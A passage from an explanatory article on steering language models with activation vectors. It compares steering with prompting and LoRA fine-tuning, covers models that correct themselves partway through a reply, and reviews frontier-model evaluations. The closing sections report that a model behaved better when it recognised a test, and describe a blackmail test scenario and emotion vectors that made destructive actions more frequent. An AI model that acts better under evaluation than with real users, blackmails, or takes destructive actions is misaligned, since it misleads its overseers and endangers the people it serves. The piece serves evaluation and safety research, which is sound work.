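*AxBench* measures only how well an answer expresses the concept, how relevant it is and how fluent it is. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two models with a much wider set of measures, including mathematics, knowledge, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No method that steers activations made the model express the concept more strongly than the written instruction did without doing more damage overall. The table shows some of their results on the smaller model, for prompts in English and in four other languages. Concept and relevance scores run from 0 to 2.

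| Method | Gain in concept score, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Share of overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

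Heyman and Vandeputte's method expresses the concept most strongly, but its answers stray further from the question than those produced by prompting. Whether a stronger concept justifies less relevant answers depends on the purpose. Yang and colleagues measure overall damage by averaging eleven scores equally, but a hospital would weight them differently from a games company. For most methods, prompts in other languages left the concept about as strong but made the answers less relevant, so a developer who checked only the concept would think the vector had transferred well.

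Fine-tuning isn't a safe default either. When Luo and colleagues tested LoRA for comparison, it steered less strongly than their corrected vectors on every behaviour and cut accuracy on school maths from 75.2% to 29.0%. The damage grew as they added training examples, so a fine-tuned assistant needs the same full test plan as a steered one.

The size of the gap also depends on how specific the request is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), vectors matched or beat prompts for the broadest descriptions of a trait but fell further behind as the descriptions became more detailed. The medical assistant's rule is detailed, since it must resist bare objections and accept good reasons, which favours starting with a written instruction. A vector becomes attractive when users keep arguing the assistant out of its instructions, or when the developers need finer control over strength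 than wording gives them.

### Models that recover midway

A steered model can also correct itself partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday things while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly sensible explanation, with the steering still on.

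The 70-billion-parameter model restarted and improved 3.8% of its steered answers, while the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at moderate steering strengths, because weak steering gave the model nothing to correct and strong steering left it repeating itself. When the prompt told the model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, the rate rose to 14.8%.

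The steered model seems to detect its errors mostly from the text it has written, rather than from the interference in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone astray, it restarted more often than the steered model did, and nearly always successfully. The text doesn't fully explain how well the steered model stays on topic after restarting. Its answers improved about twice as much after a natural restart as they did when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the rate of recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%.

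Instructing a model to resist only harmful steering would not work, because the model cannot identify which vectors its developers added. The vectors in these experiments were unrelated to the question. A vector for firmness is much more relevant to a conversation about a disputed warning, so the medical assistant may recover less often. But a reply that defends the warning in its first sentence and withdraws it in its fourth would pass any test that grades only the opening, so testers should let every reply finish and count the restarts.

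### From small open models to frontier ones

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, because steering requires access to activations. Some of it probably applies to other models, since Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in two quite different models. But steering strengths and failure rates transfer poorly, as the differences between Gemma and Qwen show, and small models rarely recover midway through an answer. Developers of a large model should expect the same kinds of fault, but they will have to measure how often each one occurs.

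There is little evidence from frontier models, and most of it comes from companies that steer their own models to test them. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along autoencoder features related to evaluations before releasing it in 2025. The worry was that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic used interpretability methods again in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in the model's 2026 system card.

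According to the passage of that card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's representations of being tested made it modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist misuse. Results on other evaluations changed little. The model may behave better when it detects a test, in which case ordinary evaluations overstate how well it behaves. According to the card, it is also possible that checking for a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case steering removed a safeguard that would have worked with real users too.

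A third explanation is that almost any vector would have had a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the method on a scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. gentic.news reports that control vectors with no intended connection to evaluations changed behaviour as much as the vectors designed for the purpose. The researchers had checked that steering didn't ruin the model's general abilities, so passing that check doesn't prove that a vector acts through the concept it names. The medical assistant's test plan should therefore include several control vectors of the same length as the firmness vector, and credit the firmness vector only with improvement beyond what they produce.

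According to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that steering the model with vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions made them rarer. A developer who added a cheerfulness vector to improve the medical assistant's tone would have had no obvious reason to check whether it also made the assistant more reckless with doses.
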